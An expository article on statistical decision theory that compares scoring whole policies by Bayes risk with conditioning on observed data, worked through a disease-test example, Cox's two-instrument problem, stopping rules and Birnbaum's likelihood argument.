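# Evaluating Policies Across Possible Observations versus Conditioning on the Data Observed

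## Two ways to evaluate a decision

Decision theory studies how to choose when the result of a choice depends on facts the chooser does not know. The chooser usually gets some evidence before acting, such as a medical test result for a doctor or past share prices for an investor. There are two ways to evaluate the decision. One is to ask which act has the best expected result given the evidence observed, which is called data-conditioned evaluation. The other, policy-level evaluation, is to ask how well a policy does across all the evidence that might be observed, judged from before any of it arrives. A policy is a complete plan that specifies an act for each possible observation.

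In ordinary problems, both ways of evaluating a decision lead to the same choice, so a statistician can use whichever is easier to compute. But this agreement depends on assumptions, and statisticians, game theorists and philosophers have all found cases where at least one assumption fails. The definitions come first because much of the disagreement is about which of several things people are comparing.

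### States, observations, acts and policies

The vocabulary goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald and his 1950 book *Statistical Decision Functions*. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) reviews his set-up, and university courses still teach it in much the same form. It has five parts:

- The *state*, $\theta$, is the fact that the chooser does not know.
- The *observation*, $x$, is the data. Each state produces each observation with a known probability, $P(x \mid \theta)$.
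- The *act*, $a$, is what the chooser finally does.
- The *loss*, $L(\theta, a)$, is a number for how badly act $a$ turns out in state $\theta$. It is utility with the sign reversed, so smaller is better.
- The *policy*, $\delta$, assigns an act to every possible observation, so that $\delta(x)$ is the act to perform after seeing $x$. It may also assign a lottery over acts. Statisticians say "decision rule" or "decision function", and game theorists say "strategy".

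A policy must specify an action for every possible observation, including those that never occur. In the section *Policies* of their artificial intelligence textbook, Poole and Mackworth give the example of someone who hears one of three weather forecasts and then decides whether to take an umbrella. There are eight possible policies, including foolish ones such as taking the umbrella only when the forecast is sunny.

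To score a policy, start by holding the state fixed. The data could still come out in various ways, and the policy would respond to each. Its *risk* is the loss it incurs on average over those possibilities:

$$R(\theta, \delta) = \sum_x L(\theta, \delta(x))\, P(x \mid \theta)$$

Using the average loss is a convention. Evans (2026), in *Theory of Statistical Inference*, notes that one could use the median or another quantile instead, and briefly asks whether choosing the mean is arbitrary. A more practical difficulty is that risk is a separate number for each state, and the chooser does not know the state. A policy may do well for one value of $\theta$ and badly for another. As LaValle (2020) observes in *Bayesians vs. frequentists*, a single policy is rarely best in every state, so the chooser usually cannot pick one by risk alone.

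One remedy is to bring in a *prior*, $\pi$, which gives the probability of each state before any data arrive. Averaging the risk with the prior as weights yields the *Bayes risk*, a single number for the whole policy:

$$r(\pi, \delta) = \sum_\theta \pi(\theta)\, R(\theta, \delta)$$

Data-conditioned evaluation uses the same prior differently. Once $x$ is in hand, the chooser multiplies the prior probability of each state by the probability that this state would have produced $x$, and rescales the products so that they add up to one. The result is the *posterior*, $\pi(\theta \mid x)$. Each act then has a *posterior expected loss*:

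$$\rho(a \mid x) = \sum_\theta L(\theta, a)\, \pi(\theta \mid x)$$

Risk is the average loss over possible datasets for a fixed state, and most of those datasets will never be observed. Posterior expected loss is the average loss over possible states, given the observed data. Bayes risk averages the loss over both states and datasets.

### A worked example: the disease test

Suppose that one in ten patients at a clinic has a disease. A test is positive for 90% of the sick patients and 20% of the healthy ones. The doctor sees the test result and then decides whether to treat the patient. Leaving a sick patient untreated is a loss of 10, treating a healthy patient is a loss of 1, and the other two combinations have no loss.

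With two possible observations and two acts, there are four deterministic policies. The obvious one is to treat only after a positive result. If the patient is sick, the test misses the disease with probability 0.1 and the loss from a miss is 10, so the risk is 1. If the patient is healthy, the test gives a false alarm with probability 0.2 and the loss from needless treatment is 1, so the risk is 0.2. The policy's Bayes risk is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. The risks of the other three policies are calculated the same way.

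| Policy | Risk if sick | Risk if healthy | Bayes risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat only after a positive result | 1 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Always treat | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Never treat | 10 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Treat only after a negative result | 9 | 0.8 | 1.62 |

The middle columns show LaValle's difficulty, since the best policy is to always treat if the patient is sick and to never treat if the patient is healthy. Even without a prior, the doctor can rule out treating only after a negative result, because it does worse in both states than treating only after a positive one. Statisticians say that the better policy *dominates* the worse one, and that the worse one is *inadmissible*. To choose among the other three, the doctor needs something more, which here is the prior. With it, treating only after a positive result is best by a wide margin.

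The other way to evaluate the decision starts from the test result the doctor has observed. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 are sick and 900 are healthy. The test is positive for 90 of the sick and 180 of the healthy, so the probability of disease after a positive result is 90/270, or 1/3. It is negative for 10 of the sick and 720 of the healthy, so the probability after a negative result is 10/730, or 1/73.

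After a positive result, treating has a posterior expected loss of 2/3 and not treating has one of 10/3, so the doctor should treat. After a negative result, treating has a posterior expected loss of 72/73 and not treating has one of 10/73, so the doctor should not treat. Together, these two choices form the policy with the lowest expected loss in the table. A positive result has probability 0.27 and a negative one 0.73, so the policy's expected loss is again 0.27 × 2/3 + 0.73 × 10/73 = 0.28.

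The two methods also agree for other prior probabilities of disease, because they change their advice at the same points. Treating is worthwhile whenever the probability of disease is above 1/11. If fewer than one patient in 46 had the disease, even a positive result would leave the probability below that threshold, and the table, recomputed for the new prior, would favour never treating. If more than four in nine had it, even a negative result would leave the probability above the threshold, and the table would favour always treating. Kasy (2026), in *Statistical decision theory*, states the general result that minimising posterior expected loss separately for every observation produces a policy with the lowest possible Bayes risk. The proof is short, but the conditions it needs are important.

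Even here, the two methods differ in how much work they require. A doctor who conditions on the result needs only one posterior, for the patient being treated. A doctor who compares policies must also consider results that this patient did not get. This is easy with one test, but five yes-or-no tests give 32 possible patterns of results and over four billion deterministic treatment policies. Poole and Mackworth warn that listing the policies to find the best one is hopelessly inefficient, and Kempthorne (2016), in *Decision Theoretic Framework*, teaches the posterior calculation as the way to avoid the search.

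### Three distinctions that often get run together

Much of the writing on policies and acts borrows the labels "Bayesian" and "frequentist" from a long-running debate in statistics. Strictly, the labels refer to the meaning of probability. Bayesians treat it as a degree of belief, so they are willing to put a prior on $\theta$. Frequentists treat it as a long-run frequency, which a fixed unknown fact does not have. In practice, people use the labels to cover much more. Steinhardt (2012), in *Beyond Bayesians and Frequentists*, summarises the difference by saying that Bayesian decision theory adds a prior and then optimises average performance instead of worst-case performance. In a later essay, *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, he admits to calling everything non-Bayesian "frequentist" for simplicity. One reader of the 2012 essay objected that expected value and worst case seemed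 "kind of orthogonal issues" to the Bayesian-frequentist divide. The reader was largely right, and there are three issues to separate.

Whether someone evaluates whole policies or single acts does not settle whether they use a prior. Wald suggested minimising Bayes risk when the chooser has a subjective distribution over states, which means scoring whole policies with a prior. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, contrasts this with the "conditional Bayes" approach, which computes a posterior first and then turns to the decision. Both approaches use a prior, and it can be the same one. Poole and Mackworth likewise score a policy by adding up the utility of each possible world in which the agent follows it, weighted by the probability of that world.

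Policy-level evaluation is natural when people must choose a procedure before they have the data. In *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) propose that machine learning researchers judge prediction methods this way. Researchers usually test a method on data held back from the sample they have. Dominitz and Manski would instead assess it across all the training samples that could have arisen, and across the populations that might have produced them. In their proposal, the training sample is the observation and the prediction method is the policy.

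Average and worst-case criteria are two ways to combine a policy's results in different states into one verdict. The usual worst-case criterion is *minimax*, which picks the policy whose highest risk is lowest. An example from Steinhardt shows that the choice between average and worst case arises even when there is no observation and a policy is just an act. An unknown number lies between 1 and $N$. The chooser may decline to play and get 0, or name a number in that range, which wins 1 if it differs from the unknown number and loses 1 if it matches. Someone guarding against the worst case declines. Someone who thinks every number is equally likely plays, for an expected gain of $(N-2)/N$, which is close to 1 when $N$ is large. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) also presents average and worst-case criteria for acts before it introduces sample data, and treats them as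 rival ways to handle an unknown state.

The two criteria can also select different policies when policies can respond to data. In Kempthorne's example, an oil prospector looks at a rock formation that hints at the presence or absence of oil, then drills, sells the rights or sells part of them. With a prior probability of 0.2 for oil, the policy with the lowest Bayes risk is to sell the rights regardless of how the rock looks. Its Bayes risk is 2.8, but its risk is 10 if there is oil. Of the nine deterministic policies, the one with the lowest maximum risk is to drill when the rock looks promising and sell when it does not. Its risk never exceeds 5.4, and its Bayes risk is 4.92. Both criteria are used here to choose a policy, so the disagreement does not come from the difference between choosing policies and choosing acts.

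"Worst case" needs some care here. Minimax looks for the worst *state*, and within each state it still averages over the data. In the disease test, treating only after a positive result has a maximum risk of 1, although an individual patient can suffer a loss of 10. (Always treating has a maximum risk of 1 too, so the worst case does not separate the two policies that the Bayes risk separates so clearly.)

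Whether the chooser has a prior is a different question from whether the chooser judges policies by their average or their worst case. The two are easy to confuse because people often turn to the worst case when they have no prior they trust. But someone with a good prior may still want a guarantee, and someone with no prior can at least discard dominated policies, as the doctor could. The two questions are still related, because averaging over states requires weights. Kasy points out that any non-negative weights with a finite, positive total become a prior once rescaled to add up to one. A chooser who averages over states therefore has a prior in the mathematical sense, even if they don't call it one.

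### The question

Philosophers also disagree about how an act must be connected to an outcome for the outcome to count in its favour. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) ranks acts by what they would bring about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the probabilities of outcomes depend on the option chosen, and CDT takes this dependence "to be causal rather than merely evidential". *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) ranks acts by the outcomes one would expect on learning that the agent had performed them. Under EDT, a good outcome therefore counts in favour of an act that is a sign of it, even if the act does nothing to produce it.

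CDT and EDT agree about the disease test because, once the doctor has the result, the decision to treat neither causes the disease nor gives any further evidence of it. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* requires this kind of independence in any adequate table of states and acts. The doctor's policy also does not affect the test result. Some problems lack these forms of independence, and one proposal for handling them is *updateless decision theory* (UDT), a family of theories that choose by prior expected utility without first conditioning on the observation.

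In the discussion under the 2012 essay, a commenter who appears to be Steinhardt suggested that frequentist ideas might help patch holes in Bayesian epistemology, citing UDT as an example and calling it "a very frequentist thing to do". By the distinctions above, the comparison holds on one of three points. UDT resembles Wald's theory in scoring plans across observations that might not occur, but it has a prior and takes an average.

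The suggestion leaves open which failures of Bayesian decision theory, if any, policy-level evaluation can repair. The form of the theory that conditions on the data and then picks the act with the lowest posterior expected loss can fail in several situations, such as when the chooser has no prior worth trusting or faces a predictor, someone who forecasts the chooser's policy and acts on the forecast. An improvement counts as a repair by policy-level evaluation only if it comes from scoring whole policies, rather than from guarding against the worst case or swapping one prior for another.

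## When the two evaluations agree

In the disease test, comparing policies and conditioning on the result gave the same advice because Bayes risk is a weighted sum of posterior expected losses, with one term for each possible observation. Choosing the action with the lowest posterior expected loss for each observation therefore minimizes the whole sum.

### The proof

The proof begins with the definition of Bayes risk, with the risk written out in full:

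$$r(\pi, \delta) = \sum_\theta \pi(\theta) \sum_x P(x \mid \theta)\, L(\theta, \delta(x))$$

This adds up one number for every pair of a state and an observation, namely the loss in that case times the probability that the case occurs. The order of addition makes no difference to the total, so the terms can be grouped by observation instead of by state. Let $m(x) = \sum_\theta \pi(\theta) P(x \mid \theta)$ be the overall probability of seeing $x$. By Bayes' theorem, $\pi(\theta) P(x \mid \theta)$ equals $m(x)\, \pi(\theta \mid x)$. Since $m(x)$ is the same for every state, it moves outside the inner sum, and what remains inside is the posterior expected loss:

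$$r(\pi, \delta) = \sum_x m(x) \sum_\theta \pi(\theta \mid x)\, L(\theta, \delta(x)) = \sum_x m(x)\, \rho(\delta(x) \mid x)$$

Each act $\delta(x)$ now appears in only one term, so changing what the policy prescribes after a positive result does not affect the term for a negative result. The weight $m(x)$ does not depend on the act, so it does not affect which act is best. The policy with the lowest Bayes risk therefore picks, for each observation, the act with the lowest posterior expected loss.

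For the disease test, the terms are as follows.

| Result | Probability | Term if the doctor treats | Term if the doctor does not treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Negative | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.10 |

Each of the four policies takes one number from each row, and the four sums are the Bayes risks found earlier: 0.28, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.62. The best policy takes the smaller number from each row.

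The converse also holds. Lim (2026) states in *Partially Identified Ambiguity* that a policy minimises Bayes risk if and only if it minimises posterior expected loss at almost every observation. "Almost" exempts observations that have zero probability under the prior. They have zero weight in the sum, so a policy can prescribe anything for them without raising its Bayes risk.

### Normal form and extensive form

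Decision analysts call the two calculations the *normal form* and the *extensive form*. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) considered a chooser who picks an experiment and then acts on its result. In the normal form, the chooser compares complete strategies, each of which specifies an experiment and an act for every result it might have. In the extensive form, the chooser finds the best act for each possible result separately, then uses those answers to pick the experiment.

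Raiffa and Schlaifer proved that the two forms lead to the same course of action, and then used only the extensive form for the rest of the book. They chose it partly because it takes less work, since results other than the one observed matter only when someone is deciding whether to run an experiment. The doctor's best expected loss is 0.28 with the test and 0.9 without it, so the test is worth ordering if running it adds less than 0.62 to the expected loss.

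However, the extensive form requires more probabilities. Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, describes teaching it as a tree with four moves: the chooser picks an experiment, chance picks the result, the chooser picks an act, and chance reveals the state. Working backwards through the tree requires a probability for each chance move, and these probabilities come from a prior. When he taught at Columbia, Raiffa had little use for the tree, because statisticians who rejected subjective probability accepted only the probabilities of results given a state. Those probabilities are enough to calculate risk, so a chooser with no prior can at least begin the normal-form analysis.

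People have argued about which of the two forms is more fundamental, even though they agree. According to *Econometrics For Decision Making*, the statistician James Berger knew of the equivalence but still called the conditional view "correct" and Wald's view "bizarre". The theorem alone cannot support that verdict, because it shows only that the two forms are equivalent.

### What the proof uses

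The proof is short because the definitions do much of the work. It relies on seven conditions.

| Condition | Where the proof uses it | A case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The chooser has one prior and trusts it | The same $\pi$ supplies the weights in both calculations | The evidence leaves a forecaster with several priors |
| The chooser ranks options by expected value | An average splits into separate terms for each observation | A cautious chooser minimises the worst case |
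| The policy does not affect the probabilities of the data | $P(x \mid \theta)$ is the same for every policy | A predictor forecasts the policy and decides what to show the agent |
| The loss depends only on the act taken at the observation made | $L(\theta, \delta(x))$ contains one act | A regulator fines a hospital for what its protocol prescribes in cases that never arise |
| The chooser meets each observation once and remembers it | Each observation contributes one term, with one act in it | A driver passes two identical exits and forgets the first |
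| The chooser can work out and carry out any policy | The act at one observation can change while the others stay fixed | A clinic must handle all patients alike, whatever their results |
| There are finitely many possibilities, or the sums converge | The order of addition does not matter | A prior spreads equal weight over infinitely many states |

The two methods can give different answers if the clinic must handle all patients alike. Its only feasible policies are then to treat everyone, with a Bayes risk of 0.9, and to treat no one, with a Bayes risk of 1.0, so treating everyone is better. But for a patient with a negative result, treatment has a posterior expected loss of 72/73, against 10/73 for no treatment. Both calculations are right. They differ because the clinic can no longer choose from each row of the table separately.

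The expected-value condition can also fail when the chooser's criterion does not rank every pair of options. *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (2011) deals with criteria that may accept several options. Suppose a chooser faces two decision points with two acts at each, which makes four plans, and the criterion accepts only "left, then left" and "right, then right". Instructions given separately for each point would have to permit both acts at both points, so they would also permit the two mixed plans that the criterion rejected. In this case, the extensive form cannot express the answer that the normal form gives.

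For the last condition, Lim assumes a finite set of acts and a bounded loss. This is enough to apply Fubini's theorem, which states when the order of two sums or integrals can be swapped. Without an assumption like this, every policy may have an infinite Bayes risk even though each act has a finite posterior expected loss.

The seven conditions together guarantee agreement, but the two evaluations can still agree when one condition fails. For example, a doctor who is unsure whether to use a prior of one in ten or one in five would, with either prior, treat only after a positive result.

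### What admissibility shows about priors

The agreement theorem requires a prior, and a theorem of Wald's appears to supply one. Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) treats policies that minimise average risk and policies that minimise maximum risk as two kinds of solution to the same general problem. His *complete class theorem* connects both kinds to admissibility. Under fairly mild conditions, every admissible policy either minimises Bayes risk for some prior or is a limiting case of policies that do.

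With two states, a graph shows why. Each policy is a point, with its risk if the patient is sick on the horizontal axis and its risk if the patient is healthy on the vertical axis. Lotteries between policies fill in the region between the points, which the lecture notes *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* call the "risk body". The admissible policies lie along its lower-left edge. In the disease test, this edge runs from always treating, at (0, 1), to treating only after a positive result, at (1, 0.2), and then to never treating, at (10, 0).

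The edge bulges towards the origin, so at any point on it one can draw a straight line that touches the region without cutting into it. The slope of the line gives the relative weights of the two states, and those weights are a prior. Along the first stretch of the edge, the doctor accepts 1 more unit of risk for sick patients in return for 0.8 units less for healthy ones. These changes balance when the probability of disease is 4/9. Along the second stretch, the doctor accepts 9 more units for sick patients in return for 0.2 units less for healthy ones, and the changes balance at a probability of 1/46. The doctor's best policy changed at these same two probabilities.

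Someone who asks only that no other policy dominate theirs will therefore choose as if they had a prior, at least when there are finitely many states. By the agreement theorem, they will also choose as if they had conditioned that prior on the data. Raiffa and Schlaifer gave an informal proof of a similar claim, that self-consistent choice among risk functions implies numerical weights on the states.

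The prior for which an admissible policy minimises Bayes risk need not be one the decision maker believes. Suppose a doctor wants the lowest possible maximum risk and is willing to randomise. The doctor should treat every patient with a positive result and a randomly chosen 4/9 of those with a negative one. The risk is then 5/9 whether the patient is sick or healthy, and no policy has a lower maximum. This policy is admissible, and it minimises Bayes risk for a prior of 4/9. But the doctor knows that only one patient in ten has the disease, and with that prior the policy's Bayes risk is about 0.56, about twice the lowest possible. The implied prior also depends on the losses. If leaving a sick patient untreated were a loss of 20 instead of 10, the implied prior would be 2/7, although the disease would be no less common.

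Admissibility does not show that whoever chose the policy believes the implied prior, that the prior is reasonable, or that it will suit the next problem. An admissible policy also need not be good. For example, always treating is admissible, but when one patient in ten is sick, it does much worse than a policy slightly dominated by treating only after a positive result.

The converse of Wald's theorem, that a policy with the lowest Bayes risk is admissible, holds if there are finitely many states and the prior gives each a positive probability, because any policy that dominated such a policy would have a lower average risk. If the prior gives some state zero probability, a policy with the lowest Bayes risk may be inadmissible. For example, a doctor who is certain that nobody is sick has no reason to prefer one way of handling sick patients to another, so she might choose a dominated policy.

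### Free information

The statistician I. J. Good published another result of this kind in 1967. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, summarise it as the advice to look before you leap if looking is free, meaning that a rational agent will make any free and relevant observation before choosing an act.

The proof compares two totals from the table of terms for the disease test. Without the test, the doctor must pick one act for everybody, so the total is the sum of one column, either 0.9 or 1.0. With the test, the doctor can pick the smaller number in each row, for a total of 0.28. Picking the smaller number in each row can never give a larger total than picking the best column, because the doctor can still pick the same column every time.

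Good assumed that the agent maximises expected utility, and that observing does not affect the facts on which the acts' success depends. He also assumed that the agent expects to condition on the result and then act on it. A doctor who knew they would read the results backwards, treating only after a negative one, should skip even a free test, because their expected loss would be 1.62 with the test and 0.9 without it.

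Ahmed and Salow give two counterexamples that challenge other assumptions. In the first, a clock has no markings and its one hand can point in any of 60 directions. A quick look narrows the direction only to the true position and its two neighbours. If the hand is at 52, the agent learns that it is at 51, 52 or 53, and so becomes two-thirds confident that the number is odd. If it is at 53, the agent becomes two-thirds confident that it is even. The agent can buy either of two bets for 60 cents each, one paying a dollar if the number is odd and the other a dollar if it is even. The agent should buy neither bet without looking, but after looking will always buy the losing one.

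The agreement theorem depends on the same point, although its notation does not show this. The posterior $\pi(\theta \mid x)$ conditions on the fact *that $x$ was the observation*. An agent who knew that their evidence was exactly "51, 52 or 53" could infer that the hand was at 52, since no other position produces that evidence. Ahmed and Salow's agent cannot tell exactly what their evidence is, so the agent conditions only on its content. Ahmed and Salow accept that this description of perception is open to dispute, but argue that Good's theorem is not a platitude if it depends on how that dispute is resolved.

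The other counterexample drops the assumption that people maximize expected utility, and uses the Allais paradox. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets, many people prefer 5 million dollars on tickets 2 to 11 over 1 million on tickets 1 to 11. If both options also pay 1 million on tickets 12 to 100, many of the same people switch, because the second option now pays 1 million for certain. Suppose they can learn, before choosing, whether the ticket number is above 11. If it is, the two options in each pair pay the same. If it is not, both pairs offer the same choice, so these people can no longer prefer different options in the two pairs. In at least one pair, then, learning this can only make them willing to take the option they rejected beforehand, which gives them a reason not to learn it. Ahmed and Salow claim only that these preferences are not obviously irrational.

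They propose Conditionality, a weaker principle about policies that survives both cases. Under this principle, a rational agent will make their act depend on the true answer to any question whenever they can do so freely. The agent does not have to learn the answer. For example, a computer could place the bet according to a fact that the agent never finds out. The principle holds because the possible policies for responding to the answer include every fixed act, so the best policy is at least as good as the best fixed act, whatever the agent is maximising.

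### Conditioning as the best plan for belief

The same algebra can also justify conditioning as a way of revising beliefs. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) reconstructs an argument that P. M. Brown published in 1976. An agent chooses a rule for updating beliefs and later uses the updated beliefs to choose an act. For each possible piece of evidence, the act that is best by the conditional probabilities does at least as well, on average over the cases where that evidence is true, as the act chosen under any other rule. Weighting these averages by the probability of each piece of evidence and adding them up shows that no other rule has a higher expected utility than conditioning.

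In Brown's argument, beliefs have value only through the acts they produce, so a bad belief often has the same value as a good one. In the clinic, any probability of disease above 1/11 leads the doctor to treat, so a doctor who takes a positive result to mean a 90% chance of disease will do exactly as well as one who correctly calculates 1/3.

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, close this gap by scoring the beliefs themselves. Their score, epistemic utility, measures how good a set of beliefs is given how things really are. They prove that, under certain conditions, conditioning is the only updating rule that maximises expected epistemic utility. The central condition in such arguments is *strict propriety*, which means that anyone with coherent probabilities expects their own to score better than any others.

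One strictly proper score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for a sick patient, 0 for a healthy one). Lower scores are better. A doctor who conditions on the test result has an expected score of about 0.070, and a doctor who ignores the test and always says 10% has an expected score of 0.09. A doctor who says 90% after a positive result but conditions correctly after a negative one has an expected score of about 0.157, which is worse than ignoring the test.

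### From the best plan to the act

These results show that conditioning is the best plan when judged before the evidence arrives, but they do not yet show that the agent must condition once it has arrived.

Suppose the doctor planned to condition on the test result, and it is negative. If the doctor leaves the patient untreated because this has the lower posterior expected loss, that reason assumes the doctor should use the posterior, which is what needed justifying. If the doctor instead compares the two acts under the prior, treating has an expected loss of 0.9 and not treating 1.0, so the doctor should treat, contrary to the plan. The doctor therefore needs a further reason to follow the plan. Evans makes this step explicit in his lectures. He defines the best policy by its average risk under the prior, then introduces the posterior through a separate "principle of conditional probability".

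One way to connect the two evaluations is through a principle of resolve, on which one should carry out the plan that was best beforehand unless something happens that the plan did not cover. On this view, the doctor should condition because conditioning is part of the best policy. The principle does not apply to evidence that nobody had thought to plan for.

The two evaluations also agree if we keep the original probabilities but count only the cases that the evidence leaves open. After a negative result, this gives 0.72 for treating and 0.10 for not treating, as in the second row of the table of terms. These numbers differ from the posterior expected losses only by the factor $m(x)$, so they rank the acts the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* proves the corresponding result for beliefs. If the score is strictly proper, conditioning on the evidence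 is best by the agent's original probabilities, counting only the cases where the evidence is true.

Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew used this second idea to argue for conditioning. Pettigrew later gave up the argument and then changed his mind again, as he explains in *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023). But the premise is very close to the conclusion. Conditioning discards the cases that the evidence rules out and rescales the rest, and the rescaling doesn't change which act comes out best. Anyone who doubts that they should condition is therefore likely to doubt the premise too.

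When all seven conditions hold, the doctor should choose the same act under either principle. When the third condition fails because a predictor responds to the policy, resolve can require an act that looks worse in every case the evidence leaves open. A defender of data-conditioned evaluation would reject that act, but then cannot rely on Brown's argument or Greaves and Wallace's, because both justify conditioning by scoring whole policies in advance.

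## The objection that unobserved data are irrelevant

By the agreement theorem, someone who minimises Bayes risk chooses the same acts as someone who conditions on the data. But many statisticians use no prior and instead judge a method by its *error rates*, meaning how often it would go wrong if used repeatedly. The classical objection is that these rates depend on data that never occurred, so they can be misleading about the evidence someone has.

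### Cox's two instruments

Cox (1958), in *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference*, gave the standard example. A coin toss decides which of two instruments measures an unknown quantity $\theta$. Both give normally distributed readings centred on $\theta$, but one is much more precise. The statistician knows which instrument was used.

Suppose the standard deviations are 1 and 10, and the statistician wants an interval around the reading that contains $\theta$ 95% of the time. Going 1.96 standard deviations either side of the reading gives 95% coverage with each instrument. But if coverage has to be 95% only on average over the coin toss, the statistician can make the intervals shorter on average by widening the precise instrument's interval a little and narrowing the other one a lot. This works because the same extra width adds much more coverage with the precise instrument.

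| Instrument | Half-width for 95% with each | Half-width for 95% on average | Coverage of the second policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 1.96 | 2.72 | 99.4% |
| Imprecise | 19.6 | 16.8 | 90.6% |

The second policy's intervals are about a tenth shorter on average, and no policy of this kind with 95% average coverage does better. But when the statistician reports "95% confidence", the implied miss rate of one in 20 is correct only for someone who does not know which instrument was used. The interval misses $\theta$ about one time in 11 with the imprecise instrument and about one time in 155 with the precise one. *Cox's (1958) weighing machine example* (2017) has a simpler version with two scales, one always right and the other right half the time. A person who picks a scale at random will get the right weight three-quarters of the time, but that figure is no use to someone who knows they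 are using the bad scale.

Cox's own calculation was for a test of whether $\theta$ is zero, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Testing separately for each instrument means rejecting zero when the reading is more than 1.64 of that instrument's standard deviations above zero. The test most likely to detect a true value about as large as the imprecise instrument's standard deviation instead uses thresholds of roughly 1.28 standard deviations for the imprecise instrument and 5 for the precise one. With standard deviations of 1 and 10 and a true value of 10, this raises the average chance of detection from 63% to 69%, but it also raises the imprecise instrument's false-alarm rate to 10%. Cox accepted such a test if the aim is a rule with specified long-run properties, but he thought it was "surely no good" if the aim is to say "what we can learn from the data that we have".

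### The same intervals from a posterior

Nothing is necessarily wrong with the intervals themselves. Suppose the loss is $a$ times the length of the interval, plus 1 if the interval misses $\theta$, and the prior is flat, giving equal weight to every value of $\theta$. After a reading from an instrument with standard deviation $\sigma$, the posterior is a normal distribution centred on the reading, with the same standard deviation. An interval that extends $h$ either side of the reading then has a posterior expected loss of

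$$2ah + 2\left[1 - \Phi(h/\sigma)\right]$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The first term is the cost of length and the second is the probability of a miss. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\varphi(h/\sigma) = a\sigma$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. If $a$ is about 0.0098, the best half-widths are 2.72 for the precise instrument and 16.8 for the imprecise one.

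These are the intervals in the table. Someone who conditions on the instrument and the reading chooses the same intervals as someone who minimises average length, but reports 99.4% or 90.6% confidence instead of 95%. The dispute here is over the reported confidence and not over the act. In fact, given this loss, insisting on 95% with each instrument is a mistake. It raises the expected loss from 0.06 to 0.09 with the precise instrument and from 0.42 to 0.43 with the imprecise one. (A flat prior over the whole number line is not strictly a probability distribution, but a very wide normal prior gives almost the same intervals.)

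Cox proposed to keep error rates rather than recommend a prior, but to calculate them only over data that match the observed data in every feature that does not help to tell one value of $\theta$ from another, such as the result of the coin toss. Statisticians call such a feature an *ancillary statistic*, meaning that its probabilities do not depend on $\theta$.

According to *66 Years of Cox's (1958) Chestnut* (2024), Erich Lehmann, a leading figure among statisticians who design tests by their error rates, nonetheless held that relevant conditioning should take precedence over average power (the chance of detecting a real effect) in scientific work. He allowed that average behaviour may matter in some cases of acceptance sampling, where a buyer inspects samples to decide which batches of goods to accept. The buyer cares about the whole run of batches, while the scientist wants to interpret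 one measurement.

### The stopping rule

Conditioning on the instrument does not settle how to treat data that could have come from different plans. Someone tosses a coin, gets 9 heads and 3 tails, and wants to know whether the coin is fair or favours heads. *The likelihood principle*, a section of an online textbook, traces this example to Lindley and Phillips's *Inference for a Bernoulli process (a Bayesian view)* (1976).

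The usual frequentist answer is a *p-value*, the probability that a fair coin would produce a result at least as favourable to the rival hypothesis as the one observed. Calculating it requires a list of the possible results, which depends on why the tossing stopped. If the experimenter planned 12 tosses, the relevant results are 9, 10, 11 and 12 heads. They make up 299 of the 4,096 equally likely sequences, so the p-value is 0.073. If the experimenter planned to stop at the third tail, the relevant results are those with at least 9 heads before that tail. This happens when the first 11 tosses include at most two tails, which is true of 67 of the 2,048 equally likely sequences, so the p-value is 0.033. With the conventional threshold of 0.05, the experimenter should reject fairness under the second plan but not the first, even if both plans produced the same sequence of heads and tails.

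Let $\theta$ be the probability of heads. The probability of 9 heads and 3 tails is $220\,\theta^9(1-\theta)^3$ under the first plan and $55\,\theta^9(1-\theta)^3$ under the second, where the last toss has to be a tail. As functions of $\theta$, these are the *likelihoods* of the two results. The first is four times the second for every value of $\theta$, so the factor of four cancels when the posterior is rescaled to add up to one. With a flat prior on $\theta$, the posterior probability that the coin does not favour heads is 0.046 under either plan.

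In *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*, a discussion that L. J. Savage edited in 1962, the statistician P. Armitage said it was "quite clear" that likelihood ratios and posterior probabilities do not depend on the stopping rule. People accept the mathematics but disagree about whether it counts for or against using posteriors.

### From conditionality to likelihood

In 1962 Allan Birnbaum published an argument that anyone who agrees with Cox about the two instruments must also ignore the stopping rule. He wrote $Ev(E, x)$ for the evidence about $\theta$ from observing $x$ in experiment $E$. The lecture notes *Principles for Statistical Inference* treat $Ev$ as a function that takes an experiment and its outcome and returns an inference, such as an estimate or a 95% interval. Birnbaum's argument concerns three principles:

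- *Conditionality*: if a random device unrelated to $\theta$ picks the experiment, the outcome is the same evidence as it would be if that experiment had been the only one on offer.
- *Sufficiency*: two outcomes of one experiment are the same evidence if they differ only in details that, given the rest of the data, have the same probabilities for every $\theta$.
- *Likelihood*: two outcomes, even of different experiments, are the same evidence about $\theta$ if their likelihoods are proportional.

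Many frequentists find the first two principles natural. The third conflicts with much of what they do, since the two coin-tossing plans have proportional likelihoods but different p-values. Birnbaum's theorem is that the first two together imply the third. The proof for the coin goes as follows.

1. Imagine that the experimenter drew lots to choose between the two plans. By conditionality, 9 heads and 3 tails from the 12-toss plan is the same evidence whether the experimenter drew lots or simply chose that plan. The same goes for the third-tail plan.
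2. Treat the lottery and the tosses as one combined experiment. Given that it produced 9 heads and 3 tails, the probability that the 12-toss plan was in use is 4/5, whatever the value of $\theta$. Which plan it was is therefore a detail of the kind that sufficiency discards, and the two outcomes are the same evidence.
3. Put the equalities together. The result is the same evidence under either plan, even if nobody drew lots.

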